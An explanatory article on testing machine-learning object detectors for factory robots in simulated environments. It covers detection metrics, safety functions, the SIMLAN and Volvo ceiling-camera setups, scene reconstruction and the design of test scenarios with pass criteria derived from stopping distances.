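# Testing machine-learning object recognition in simulated factories before deployment

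## Object recognition on the factory floor

An object detector is a computer model that takes a camera image and returns a list of the things in it, each with a position and a class such as "person", "forklift" or "pallet". It learns to do this from many labelled images. Factories and warehouses use object detectors to locate people, vehicles and goods for mobile robots and other machines. Before deploying a detector in a plant, developers often test it in a simulated factory, a virtual or physical model that supplies the images in place of the real building.

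Detectors are one component of a smart factory. *Current Standards Landscape for Smart Manufacturing Systems* (Lu, Morris and Frechette, 2016), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes manufacturing systems that combine information and communication technology with intelligent software to make good use of labour, material and energy and to respond quickly to changes in demand or supply. Such a factory depends on current data about its floor, such as where each pallet is, whether a loading bay is free and who is walking in an aisle.

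The number of machines that could use this information is growing. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots (programmable arms and similar manipulators) in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. Wheeled transporters are classed separately as service robots. Of the almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, about 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Cages and cells traditionally separated industrial robots from workers, but *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a newer kind of robot that works alongside people.

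In November 2023, a robot arm crushed a man to death at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. His death drew news coverage to the question of whether robots can recognise people, though police soon disputed the first version of events. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) relayed a Yonhap news agency report that the machine had apparently failed to tell him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking. In AFP's version, published by The Malaysian Insight as *S. Korean man killed by industrial robot* (2023), the robot "identified the man as a box", a claim that Yonhap attributed to the police.

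The Associated Press spoke to the police itself a day later, and its account, published in The Star as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), is more reliable. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check the machine. The arm seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. The head of investigations at the local station stressed that the robot was not AI-powered and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second officer, who withheld his name, rejected the claim that the robot had mistaken the man for a box. Security video showed the victim near the robot holding a box, which the robot's sensors had probably detected. The police thought human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, but they had not finished investigating.

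According to the police account, the accident involved no learned detector, so it is not evidence about such systems. It does show a gap that a detector of people might fill, because the sensors could register a box but nothing in the police account suggests that they could register a person.

### Where the detectors sit

The cameras on a mobile robot face outward. In *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2026), a University of Michigan and General Motors project, Shih, Mei and colleagues put a camera and a warning light on each of the robot's four sides and divided the surrounding floor into eight zones. They focused on roughly the first half metre around the robot, where the usual laser scanners and ultrasonic sensors often miss a dropped tool or a hand. Forklifts also carry cameras, mostly to identify the pallets they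 lift.

Other detectors use ceiling cameras. *Real-Time Warehouse Monitoring with Ceiling Cameras and Digital Twin for Asset Tracking* (2025) describes a system from the Belgian research centre Flanders Make, with six cameras above a warehouse laboratory in Leuven. Its detector finds people, forklifts, pallet jacks and goods, and further software merges the six views into one map. The truck maker Volvo Group also uses ceiling cameras to steer its transporters. The cameras track people, robots and other traffic, a computer cluster merges the results into a map, and the control system sends driving commands over Wi-Fi. This arrangement keeps the vehicles simple, but an error in the shared map can reach every vehicle that relies on it. Volvo's software identifies objects by assigning every pixel of the image to a class instead of drawing boxes. Volvo tried the system in a pilot plant in Gothenburg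 before it went into production, and calls the result safe, but published no figures alongside that claim.

Cameras may also hang over a robot cell, the enclosed or marked area around a fixed arm. A detector can locate parts for the arm to pick up or report that someone has stepped inside the cell.

### What a detector returns, and how to score it

For each object it finds, a detector returns a rectangular box in the image, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is not a reliable probability unless somebody has checked it against results. The developer sets a threshold, and the software discards every box whose score falls below it.

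Scoring a detector's output requires the ground truth, meaning the true positions and classes of the objects, and a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detected box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Most tests accept a box of the right class if its IoU is at least 0.5, so a box of the right size can be off to the side by a third of the person's width and still count as correct.

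Two ratios follow. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real objects. Suppose that a small set of test images contains four people and the detector returns five boxes labelled "person". Sorted by confidence, they look like this:

| Box | Confidence | Real person? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
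| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | no | 3/4 | 3/5 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the detector raises no false alarms but misses half the people. At 0.5 it finds three of the four, with one false alarm. It misses the fourth person at every threshold. Average precision summarizes the table in one number. It is calculated by taking the precision at each row where a new person is detected (1, 1 and 3/4), adding a zero for the person who is never detected, and averaging the four values, which gives 0.69. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over all classes. If the same detector reached 0.95 on pallets, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.82, which looks respectable even though the detector missed one person in four.

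The Leuven detector reached an mAP of 0.970 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with 0.987 for people and 0.944 for pallet jacks, the weakest class. Its developers trained it on 8,610 real images and validated it on another 2,155, using staged scenes from a laboratory of about 16 by 11 metres. The score is good, but it measures performance only in that laboratory.

Shih and colleagues report an mAP of 100 percent for their robot's detector on synthetic images, made by pasting photographs of objects onto pictures of the floor. They also report per-class precision between 0.91 and 0.98 and recall between 0.82 and 0.92, which are hard to reconcile with a perfect mAP. A perfect score requires some threshold at which the detector finds every object and reports nothing false, and at any stricter threshold its precision would stay at 1. Presumably the two sets of figures come from different images or settings,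 but the paper does not explain the difference. Recall at the threshold actually in use is more informative than mAP for judging whether a robot will notice an object.

### Finding a pallet and stopping for a person

Some detectors serve productivity and others serve safety. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, cites the machinery standard EN ISO 12100, which defines a safety function as a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping for a person is therefore a safety function, while finding the next pallet usually is not. A safety function may depend on software just as it may on a light curtain or a switch, so the European Union's Machinery Regulation includes software among the possible safety components.

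A detector can go wrong in five ways, and the consequences of each depend on its job. The first is missing an object. A pallet that a forklift misses stays where it is until the next pass or until somebody complains, but a robot that misses a person may hit them. The second is reporting an object that is not there, which causes a wasted trip for the pallet finder or an unnecessary stop for the safety function. An unnecessary stop is harmless in itself, but too many slow production and give the staff a reason to raise the threshold or switch the function off.

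A detector may also get the class wrong. How much this matters depends on what the machine does with the class. The Michigan robot follows a table that tells it to stop for any part of a human body and carry on for small tools and debris under 50 millimetres. The table lists gloves in the second group, but also under protective equipment, where the robot has to stop or drive around. A detector that mistook a gloved hand for an empty glove could therefore send the robot over somebody's fingers. The same robot has a simpler sensor, a camera that watches for breaks in a laser line on the floor. In the laboratory it caught every medium and large object, including hands and shoes, and missed only very small or thin things such as zip ties, in less than five percent of trials. This sensor cannot classify objects, but the robot can stop without knowing the class. Classification lets it carry on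 when an obstacle is harmless, so a wrong class is dangerous when it makes the robot treat part of a person as a harmless object.

The system can also get an object's position wrong. An error of a few centimetres can make a fork miss the opening in a pallet. An error that small seldom matters for someone in the middle of the robot's path, but it matters a good deal for someone at the edge of the protected zone, because the system may place them outside it.

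The last error is late detection, which the usual scores do not measure. The Michigan detector takes 40 milliseconds per image and handles 25 images a second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second (an assumed speed, about a brisk walk) travels 6 centimetres in 40 milliseconds. If the detector misses a foot in five successive images and finds it in the sixth, the robot travels another 30 centimetres, most of the half-metre zone, before it begins to brake. The same delay would hardly affect a stock count.

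Recall over single images can also mislead because it doesn't show how the misses are distributed among workers. In a test with 20 workers and 50 images of each, a recall of 0.95 could mean that the detector missed each worker in two or three scattered images, and a moving robot would probably recover from that. The same score could mean that the detector found 19 workers every time and never found the twentieth, who was lying on the floor.

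The Michigan paper also gives no recall for people, the class that triggers the stop, though it shows an example image in which the detector correctly marks a foot. The ten classes in its published table are all small items: bolts, nuts, washers, connectors, wires, screwdrivers, wrenches, markers, zip ties and Allen keys.

All these figures also depend on the test conditions. Engineers therefore specify an operating domain, meaning the layout, lighting, speed, people and objects with which the system has to work. The Leuven developers are fairly candid about the limits of theirs. Very low light reduces accuracy, and large stacked goods that hide one another are difficult to detect. Fast movement causes little trouble at 10 images a second but could at a lower rate. A plant with dim aisles and high stacks would need separate evidence that the system works there.

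### Why developers simulate

Testing in the plant is the obvious way to get such evidence, but it has serious drawbacks, including danger to workers. According to Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023), the man in Goseong was examining the robot's sensor ahead of a test run. In March 2023, another robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car-parts factory in Gunsan. Measuring how reliably a vehicle stops for a fallen worker requires a person, or at least a realistic dummy, to lie in front of it.

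Testing in a working plant also disrupts its operations. *Real-Time Warehouse Monitoring with Ceiling Cameras and Digital Twin for Asset Tracking* lists cost and the disruption of daily work as obstacles to collecting realistic images. The system's developers staged their scenes in a laboratory and built a simulated copy of the same room, where the forklift needs no driver. Many of the situations a safety function must handle are very rare. A plant may run for months without a worker collapsing in an aisle just as a lamp fails, but a developer can simulate that scene a thousand times, with the worker in a different place each time.

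People have to mark the ground truth in real images by hand, which is the other major burden. The Leuven detector needed more than 10,000 annotated pictures. In a simulated scene, the software places the objects, so it can record their positions automatically. The Michigan group found no public dataset for the floor around a factory robot, so it photographed 70 items from eight angles under five kinds of lighting. A program then combined the 2,800 resulting cut-outs with 2,000 floor pictures to make 5,000 labelled scenes.

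Simulation also helps before there is any hardware to test. Shih and colleagues used a 3D model of their robot to choose where to put its camera and laser, and found that placing them farther apart vertically makes an object's height easier to measure. The Leuven team wrote a program that calculates how much of a warehouse floor a set of ceiling cameras covers. It draws the racks and walls that block the view, but does not subtract the hidden floor from the coverage figure. In a hall full of racks, the program can therefore report complete coverage even when a person is standing where no camera can see them.

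The calculation in that case is correct for the model but wrong for the building, and a detector's score on simulated people could be wrong in the same way. Plant operators, and the engineers who write safety arguments for them, have to decide whether a machine may run among real people, and simulated results are often much of the evidence they have. They need to know what success in a simulated factory allows them to conclude about the real one.

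## What a factory simulation is

A factory simulation is a model that supplies a detector's images in place of the real plant. It can be a physical site as well as a computer program. Volvo Group describes its Tuve pilot plant in Gothenburg as a production-simulating area for testing new technology, so it also counts as a factory simulation, at full size and with real cameras and people. The conclusions an engineer can draw from a successful test depend on which parts of the real plant the simulation replaces.

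| Kind | What it models | What a test can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered image set | The look of a scene at single moments | Recall, precision and position error per image | Any effect of the detector's output on the machine |
| Closed-loop simulator | Scene, machine and physics over time | Whether the machine stops, and how far from the person | Usually fine visual detail, often the true processing delay |
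| Digital twin | One particular plant, updated with its data | Performance in the current layout | Whatever the plant's sensors do not record |
| Reconstructed scene | The look of a real place on the day of filming | Recall and precision against a realistic background | Solid surfaces, changing light, later alterations |
| Generated video | Typical appearances, learned from other video | Behaviour in varied or unusual scenes | Exact positions, and so reliable ground truth |
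| Physical scale model | A small stand-in for the scene, with a real camera | The whole chain from lens to motor | Real size, mass, materials and people |

These kinds overlap. *Fotorealistisk simulering av mobila robotar i fabriksmiljöer* (Björkman, Ekström and colleagues, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, used one virtual copy of part of Volvo's Tuve factory for both an image set and a closed loop. For the image set, six virtual cameras moved through the hall and produced 6,545 pictures. For the closed loop, sixteen fixed cameras sent pictures to a segmentation model, which labels pixels as Volvo's own software does. Other software converted the positions of people and robots into floor coordinates and sent a robot a stop signal when a person stood inside a safety zone around it.

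If the model misses a person in the image set, its score drops but the next picture doesn't change. In the closed loop, the robot keeps moving, and the next pictures show it closer to the person. Delay also matters in the closed loop. The students' preferred model took 57.9 milliseconds per picture. If one computer processed all sixteen cameras in turn, a full round would take 0.93 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 1.4 metres in that time.

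Closed loops also contain shortcuts. To save computing power, the students used true positions, which only a simulator can supply, to switch off any camera with no person or robot within six metres. The loop therefore cannot reveal a false detection on an empty stretch of floor, because no camera is filming it.

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant, kept up to date with data from that plant. Björkman and colleagues trace the idea to Michael Grieves, who in 2002 described a physical world, a digital world and a link that carries data between them. People often use the term for models that lack the link. The students call their own model a digital twin, but it shows the factory as it looked when they filmed it, so if somebody later moves a rack, the virtual rack stays where it was. The Leuven warehouse system does have a link, since its cameras supply a current map of the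 floor. But such a map can record where a pallet is without recording that its plastic wrapping now reflects the lamp above it, and that reflection may confuse a detector.

Generated video is the newest kind, and for factories it is still mostly a plan. *Open-Source Simulation for Multi-Camera Robotics*, Ebadi's slides on a simulator described below, lists as future work both NVIDIA's Cosmos video models and software that repaints rendered images to look more real. The slides also list hallucination. A video model can fill an aisle with clutter without anyone drawing it, but it can also add a worker who was not specified. The labels on a rendered image remain correct after repainting only if the worker stays exactly where the renderer put him.

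### Scenes built from photographs

Drawing a factory by hand is slow, and the result tends to look too clean. 3D Gaussian splatting, the method used at Chalmers, starts from overlapping photographs. Software matches points that appear in several photographs to work out where each photograph was taken and to build a sparse cloud of points in space. At each point it places a soft, semi-transparent ellipsoid with its own size, rotation, opacity and a colour that varies with the viewing direction. It then renders the cloud from the position of a photograph and compares the two images. The software clones ellipsoids where they cover a region too thinly and splits those that are too coarse for the detail. Every hundred rounds, it deletes those that have become almost transparent. The finished cloud closely resembles the photographs, and a virtual camera can move through it.

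Björkman and colleagues filmed about 300 square metres at Tuve with a handheld device that combines four wide-angle cameras with a laser scanner. An hour-long recording took more than twelve hours to process, and parts of the building appeared twice in the result. The students think the most likely reason is that they did not end the recording with the device standing on the floor, as the manufacturer advises. A half-hour recording of a smaller area did not have this fault.

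An earlier Chalmers thesis, *Realistisk träningsdata med 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Ahmed, Bodin and colleagues, 2025), had more trouble with its model. Ellipsoids stuck up out of the floor like haze, and the upper shelves were distorted because too few photographs showed them from high up. Ceiling cameras look straight down on those shelves, so the model was weakest in a place that matters for this use. The later group filmed close to the floor to reduce the haze and put the device on an extending pole to get nearer the ceiling.

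Even a good point cloud has no solid surfaces, so a virtual worker would fall through the floor. The students added polygon surfaces for everything that people and robots could touch. In the resulting mix of points and polygons, virtual people cast no shadows on the scanned floor, and the lighting cannot easily change during a run. The software also got depth wrong. It drew a robot between two walls either in front of both or behind both, so the robot showed through a wall from some angles and vanished from others. Always drawing robots in front solved this for views from the ceiling, but presumably it also means a scanned rack can never hide a robot.

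The background may be the most convincing part of such a scene. On simulated test images, the two segmentation models reached a pixel-level IoU of 0.950 and 0.875 for the floor, but only 0.184 and 0.009 for people. The students suggest that people were too rare in the training images or too similar to their surroundings. They chose the model that scored 0.009 for people to steer the robots, because it separates individual objects better. They also report an mAP of 0.838 for this model. With four classes, that requires an average precision of at least 0.35 for people, even if the other three classes are perfect. This does not fit an IoU near zero, so one of the two figures may contain an error.

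### A toy car in a mock-up aisle

A developer could build a one-tenth-scale aisle out of cardboard, use a doll as the worker, and drive a model car with a camera through it. One such car is the Donkey Car, a kit for small self-driving vehicles. The images would have real light, lens flaws and sensor noise, and the car's computer would need real time to process each one. Rendered scenes only approximate or omit these effects. But the model is smaller than a real aisle and looks different from one.

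Building the factory at one-tenth scale does little harm to the camera image, although focusing is harder at close range. A doll 5 centimetres wide at a distance of 43 centimetres covers as many pixels as a person 50 centimetres wide at 4.3 metres, because size in the image depends only on the ratio of width to distance. Scale matters more for motion, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A full-size robot that travels at 1.5 metres a second and slows by 1.5 metres a second every second needs 75 centimetres to stop. Its model, driving at a tenth of the speed, should stop in 7.5 centimetres, but if it brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.75 centimetres. A test that counts collisions would therefore make the brakes look ten times better than they are.

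The wrong scene is a bigger problem for testing recognition, because recall on a doll among cardboard racks cannot be used to estimate recall on workers in overalls among steel ones. The mock-up can still expose a dropped connection or a late stop command, but only if the car runs the same software as the full-size machine. A good result is evidence that this software chain works, but it provides little evidence that the system can find people.

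### How a rendered test image comes about

To render an image of a worker beside a pallet, seen from the ceiling, somebody first has to build the geometry. *Simulation*, a documentation page from the Gothenburg company Infotiv, describes how its developers drew a warehouse from a blueprint in a design program, with walls along the measured lines and a slab for the floor. Ready-made doors turned into solid blocks when the developers loaded them into the simulator, so the warehouse has a hole in the wall instead of a door.

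Each surface then needs a material, which consists of a texture (a picture stretched over the surface) and settings for how it reflects light. The Infotiv developers used free stock textures for the shelves, pallets and walls, and based the floor and boxes on pictures from Volvo.

The renderer then calculates how the lights illuminate each surface. The virtual cameras in the Chalmers project captured only direct light, so the students used three directional lights instead of the usual one to imitate the hall's lighting. They took their human figures from a tool for making realistic game characters and altered stock clothing to resemble Volvo's workwear. The figures walk to random points or along a fixed route. This varies their positions, but actions such as kneeling behind a pallet or carrying a long box need separate animations.

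The camera model determines where each point lands in the image. Real lenses also bend straight lines, most visibly near the edges. A common formula describes this distortion with three radial coefficients (k1, k2, k3) and two tangential ones (p1, p2). Infotiv's page warns that OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, lists them in the order k1, k2, p1, p2, k3. Copying the five numbers across without reordering them gives the simulated camera the wrong distortion.

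A real sensor also adds grain, especially in dim light, while a renderer adds none unless the developer includes it. Dirt and compression degrade real images further. Björkman and colleagues lowered the colour saturation in a quarter of their images to resemble those from Volvo's cameras. They also laid transparent pictures of dirt, scratches and glare over two simulated images to see how these affected the segmentation models' results.

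The software makes the labels last, by rendering the same view a second time and writing each object's class number into its pixels instead of a colour. The smallest rectangle around the worker's pixels is the true box. This box can still be wrong. In the scanned scenes, the label comes from an invisible polygon model and the picture from the ellipsoids, and Ahmed and colleagues show a robot on which the two do not line up. The later group's label images showed classes but not individuals, so two workers standing shoulder to shoulder would merge into one object.

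### From the factory floor to the pixel

The camera model has two parts. The pose [R|t] converts a point from factory coordinates into coordinates measured from the camera, using a rotation R and a shift t. The intrinsics K convert the result into pixels:

```
        | fx  0   cx |
    K = | 0   fy  cy |
        | 0   0   1  |

    (x, y, z) = R · (X, Y, Z) + t
    u = fx · x/z + cx
    v = fy · y/z + cy
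```

Here fx and fy are the focal length in pixels, and (cx, cy) is the point where the camera's axis meets the image, usually near the centre. The depth z is the distance from the camera along that axis, and dividing by it makes distant objects appear smaller.

For example, a camera might be mounted 5.7 metres above the floor at factory position (10, 5), with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. It points straight down, so R reverses the Y and Z axes, and t is (−10, 5, 5.7). A worker's shoulders are 1.4 metres above the floor and half a metre apart, at (11, 5, 1.4) and (11.5, 5, 1.4). In camera coordinates, they are at (1, 0, 4.3) and (1.5, 0, 4.3). The first shoulder appears at u = 1,000 × 1/4.3 + 960, or about 1,193, and the second at about 1,309, so they are about 116 pixels apart in the image.

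If the same camera hangs 6 metres above the floor and its calibration file gives the focal length as 1,020 pixels instead of 1,000, an error of 2 percent, the simulator will draw some objects in the wrong place. A spot on the floor 3 metres to one side should appear 500 pixels from the centre of the image, but the simulator draws it at 510. Those 10 pixels correspond to 10 × 6/1,000 metres, or 6 centimetres on the floor, which could put a foot on the wrong side of a safety boundary.

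A test inside the simulator may not reveal the mistake. If the localization software reads the same faulty calibration file, it divides by 1,020 where the renderer multiplied by 1,020, and recovers the correct position. The error appears only with images from a real lens. Somebody therefore has to check the calibration against measured points in the plant, even if the simulated robot navigates well.

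### SIMLAN and Volvo's ceiling cameras

The warehouse in Infotiv's documentation is part of SIMLAN, an open-source simulator for systems with many cameras. *Vision-Based Multi-Camera Robotics Simulation* (Ebadi and Aronsson, 2026) describes the simulator in full. At the end of April, the paper was under review at a conference.

SIMLAN is modeled on Volvo's ceiling-camera system, the Generic Photo-based Sensor System (GPSS). Volvo developed GPSS because its factory floor was already crowded and building different truck models on the same line requires many different parts at the right place and time. Ebadi's slides list the drawbacks of central control, chiefly delay and the fact that a failure of the central computer affects every vehicle.

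SIMLAN reproduces this arrangement for the Tuve pilot plant. Its developers modelled the building and common objects from blueprints and tables of measurements. Volvo supplied its cameras' calibration, so the virtual cameras have the same position, direction, focal length and distortion as the real ones. This is a strength because detectors can be sensitive to the camera layout. Brorsson's poster on doctoral research at Volvo and Chalmers, *Safe and Efficient Collaborative Automation Systems*, reports that recent multi-camera pedestrian detectors work well on the camera setup they were trained with and worse on others.

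The simulation relies mainly on two established programs. Gazebo simulates the physics and renders the camera images, and ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) passes messages between the parts of the robot software. A program that receives an image through ROS 2 handles it the same way whether it comes from Gazebo or a real camera, so developers can in principle move the software from the simulator to the plant without rewriting it.

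In SIMLAN's navigation demonstration, the software searches each image for ArUco markers, printed black-and-white squares that each encode a number. It uses the marker's appearance and the camera's calibration to calculate the position and direction of the pallet truck underneath, and merges the results if several cameras see the same marker. A route planner then steers the truck, which stops if it enters a forbidden area, the cameras lose sight of it, or its collision sensor registers contact.

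The real GPSS also uses printed markers to locate its robots, so this part of the copy is reasonable. But Volvo's system also uses semantic segmentation to find people and other traffic, while SIMLAN's localization relies entirely on markers. In the demonstration as described, the truck would stop for a worker without a marker only after touching him and triggering the collision sensor. Ebadi and Aronsson leave recognition by appearance to future work. SIMLAN does supply colour images, depth and class labels, so a developer could connect a detector and test it, but the paper reports no such test and no comparison of a detector's results in simulation with those in the real plant.

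SIMLAN represents people with jointed humanoid robots that copy a real person's movements from video, because Gazebo's standard human figures follow a script and cannot interact physically with the scene. Google's MediaPipe software finds 33 points on the person's body, and a neural network converts them into settings for 47 joints. To train the network, the developers put the virtual figure into random postures, filmed it with several virtual cameras and ran MediaPipe on the images, which gave them pairs of body points and known joint settings. The method assumes that MediaPipe works equally well on simulated and real people. The paper states this assumption but does not test it, and does not report how accurate the copied postures are. Motion capture of this kind transfers only posture and movement, so clothing such as a high-visibility vest has to be added separately.

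The paper measures the simulator's speed as a real-time factor, which is simulated time divided by real time. On a workstation with between one and twelve cameras, the factor fell as the number of cameras rose. Infotiv's *SIMLAN, Simulation for Multi-Camera Robotics (4.0.1)*, the software's introductory guide, advises users to slow the simulator to a factor of around 0.05 to 0.1 before running its ready-made scenarios. At that speed, a thousand 30-second scenes would take between three and a half and seven days. Users can speed up the simulation by removing the boxes, then the shelves and finally everything except the ground, but each step also removes objects that could hide a person.

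Ebadi and Aronsson present the slower clock as an advantage, because it lets modest computers run complex software and stay synchronised with the simulation. But it can also make a safety function appear to react faster than it would in the plant. If a detector needs 58 milliseconds per image and the simulator runs at a tenth of real speed, only 5.8 milliseconds pass in the simulated factory before the result arrives, unless the simulator adds the missing delay. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels less than a centimetre in that time, compared with almost nine centimetres in the plant.

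The paper contrasts SIMLAN with NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a robot simulator that requires an NVIDIA graphics processor. SIMLAN can run without one after a small change to a configuration file. But the published speed test used a workstation with an NVIDIA card, so it does not show how well SIMLAN runs without one. The paper also does not compare the two simulators' images, a comparison that would matter more for testing a detector.

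SIMLAN is partly a product of SMILE IV, a Swedish research project on safety arguments for small autonomous vehicles. Vinnova's *Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* (2023), the funding agency's project page, lists two test cases: transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. One aim is to combine simulator data with real data while meeting safety requirements throughout the system's life. The partners are the research institute RISE, Volvo, Infotiv, Dyno Robotics and Halmstad University. The total budget is 14.46 million kronor, according to RISE's *SMILE IV* page. An earlier project in the series built a pedestrian braking system for cars and a complete safety argument for its learned detector, tested in a simulator. SMILE IV is due to end on 30 November 2026, according to Halmstad University's *SMILE IV* page, so its final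 results, and any comparison between SIMLAN and the factory at Tuve, are still to come.

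## Test scenarios, pass criteria and coverage

A simulator can produce more scenes than anyone has time to run, so test designers have to choose some of them and decide what counts as a pass. Siemens faced this problem early, with a learned grasping system called FlexGrasp.AI. *A new way for testing in the autonomous factory* (Eichenseher, 2022) reports that the company's earlier tests on physical robot cells were not automated, used scenes that varied little, gave slow feedback, produced results that were hard to reproduce, and had no measure of coverage. According to the slides, simulation solved all of these problems, and the only drawback they list is that the virtual world was too "clean".

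The slides show that simulated tests were more convenient, but they give no success rates, so they don't show that simulated tests caught more faults. The gain in coverage also needs a closer look, because the figure depends on what the designers chose to count.

### From operating domain to test list

Suppose a plant wants to test the person detector on a driverless transporter. Five factors in the operating domain could change how a person looks in the image: the light, the person's posture, how much of the body is hidden, the clothing and the background clutter. The camera's position could too, but it is fixed on a finished vehicle. The designer gives each of the five factors four levels. Light, for example, can be bright, dim, behind the person or flickering.

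Exhaustive testing runs every combination of factor levels. Five factors with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a renderer can easily produce one image for each. Every further factor with four levels multiplies the number by four, so ten factors give more than a million. If each combination were a 30-second scene in SIMLAN, run at the speed its guide recommends, the test would take between ten and twenty years.

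Random sampling picks a level for each factor at random. It is simple and works with any number of factors, but it can miss some combinations of levels. In 16 random runs, the chance that a particular pair of levels, such as crouching in dim light, appears at least once is only 64 percent.

Pairwise sampling closes these gaps. The designer picks the runs so that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. Five factors form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so there are 160 combinations to cover. One run covers ten of them, so any design needs at least 16 runs. The design below has exactly 16. Each cell is one run and gives the hidden share of the body, the clothing and the background.

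| | Standing | Bending | Crouching | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0%, vest, bare wall | 25%, grey, film | 50%, white, pallets | 75%, blue, trolleys |
| Dim | 25%, blue, pallets | 0%, white, trolleys | 75%, grey, bare wall | 50%, vest, film |
| Light behind | 50%, grey, trolleys | 75%, vest, pallets | 0%, blue, film | 25%, white, bare wall |
| Flickering | 75%, white, film | 50%, blue, bare wall | 25%, vest, trolleys | 0%, grey, pallets |

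Now suppose the detector misses a person only when three conditions coincide: the person is crouching, wears grey and has the light behind them. In the table, the crouching person in grey is in dim light, the crouching person with the light behind them wears blue, and the person in grey with the light behind them is standing. No run combines all three conditions, so the detector passes all 16 despite the fault. The design covers 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels, so it would catch a fault of this kind 25 percent of the time. Sixteen random runs would catch it 22 percent of the time. Pairwise sampling therefore has a clear advantage only for faults that need no more than two conditions.

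The test can miss even those faults, because each pair occurs in only one run. If the detector misses a backlit, crouching person in three images out of ten, it has a 70 percent chance of passing a test that uses a single image. A sensible remedy is to render each cell a hundred times, changing the person's position and the direction they face each time. This takes 1,600 images and still covers every pair, while adding some of the variety of random sampling.

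Impossible combinations also make the table harder to design. If the only people in white coats work in a laboratory where the lights never flicker, a run that combines white coats with flickering lights tests a situation that cannot occur. Deleting that run would also remove nine other pairs that no other run covers, so the designer has to rebuild the table to leave out the impossible pair and keep the rest.

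A complete pairwise test covers every pair of levels in the designer's table, which is far fewer than the pairs that occur in the plant. The detector may fail at a lamp brightness between "bright" and "dim", or because of something nobody listed as a factor. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, consider complete testing of an operating domain infeasible for images and video, because the data have too many dimensions. A detector's coverage figure is therefore meaningful only with the list of factors and levels used to calculate it.

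### A pass criterion from the hazard

The pass criterion should come from the accident that the test is meant to rule out. For the transporter, the accident is hitting a person. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres a second, its software waits for detections in three successive frames before it believes them, and its camera takes ten frames a second. Gathering the frames takes 0.3 seconds and processing another 0.2, and the vehicle then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The distance it covers before it stands still is:

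```
    gathering frames:  1.5 × 0.3        = 0.450 m
    processing:        1.5 × 0.2        = 0.300 m
    braking:           1.5² / (2 × 1)   = 1.125 m
    total                               = 1.875 m
```

A person standing in the vehicle's path must therefore be more than 1.875 metres away when the camera takes the first of the three frames. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle passes if it stops before touching anyone. With still images, the designer has to convert this criterion into a distance by which the detector must have found the person.

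The figure assumes that the person stands still. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, took a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards around machines. The transporter takes half a second to react and one and a half seconds to brake. Somebody walking towards it covers 3.2 metres in those two seconds, so the distance rises to 5.075 metres. A detector that reliably finds people at three metres would pass the test with a standing dummy but fail with a walking one.

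The same run can also pass under one criterion and fail under another. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger counted any contact with a moving robot as unsafe. In his doctoral thesis, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (2024), Huck counted a contact only if its estimated force exceeded the limit for the body part touched. One of his simulated cells had a pressure-sensitive mat that covered the front but not the sides. A worker reached in from the right and touched the robot near its base, where it moves slowly. This run passed, but it would have failed under the earlier rule. Either rule can be defended, but the designers have to choose one before they see the results.

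### Three detections in a row

Engineers often want to turn the closed-loop criterion into a required recall, since recall is easy to measure on images. Suppose the detector finds a person in 95 percent of frames and each miss is independent of the others. If the person appears at the last possible moment, the vehicle has time for only three frames, and the chance of a detection in all three is 0.95³, or 0.857. If the person comes into view 2.925 metres ahead, the vehicle has time for ten frames, and any three successive detections among them will stop it. The chance that the ten frames contain no such sequence is about six in 10,000.

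But misses usually have a cause that tends to persist from one frame to the next. In the extreme case, a detector with the same recall finds 19 workers in 20 in every frame and never finds the twentieth. The vehicle then fails to stop in 500 of 10,000 encounters, about 85 times as many as with independent misses, and extra frames don't help. Over three frames, however, this detector succeeds in 95 percent of encounters, against 85.7 percent for the one with independent misses. A test with short clips could therefore rank the more dangerous detector first.

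Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the two. A rack post, for example, might hide a worker's head for half a second and cause five misses in a row. To measure this, the test has to run whole approaches, count the encounters in which the vehicle stopped in time and record the longest gap between detections. The designers also have to change the light, clothing and background only between approaches. If the simulator changes them every frame, it breaks up the clusters of misses, and the detector looks safer than it is.

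### Two detectors with the same mAP

An mAP score does not distinguish harmless misses from dangerous ones. For example, two detectors tested on 1,000 people and 1,000 pallets might each find 950 of each, with no false alarms. Both would have an average precision of 0.95 for each class, and so an mAP of 0.95. But the 50 people missed by the first detector could all be partly hidden and more than ten metres away, while the second could miss all 50 people in the set who are crouching within four metres.

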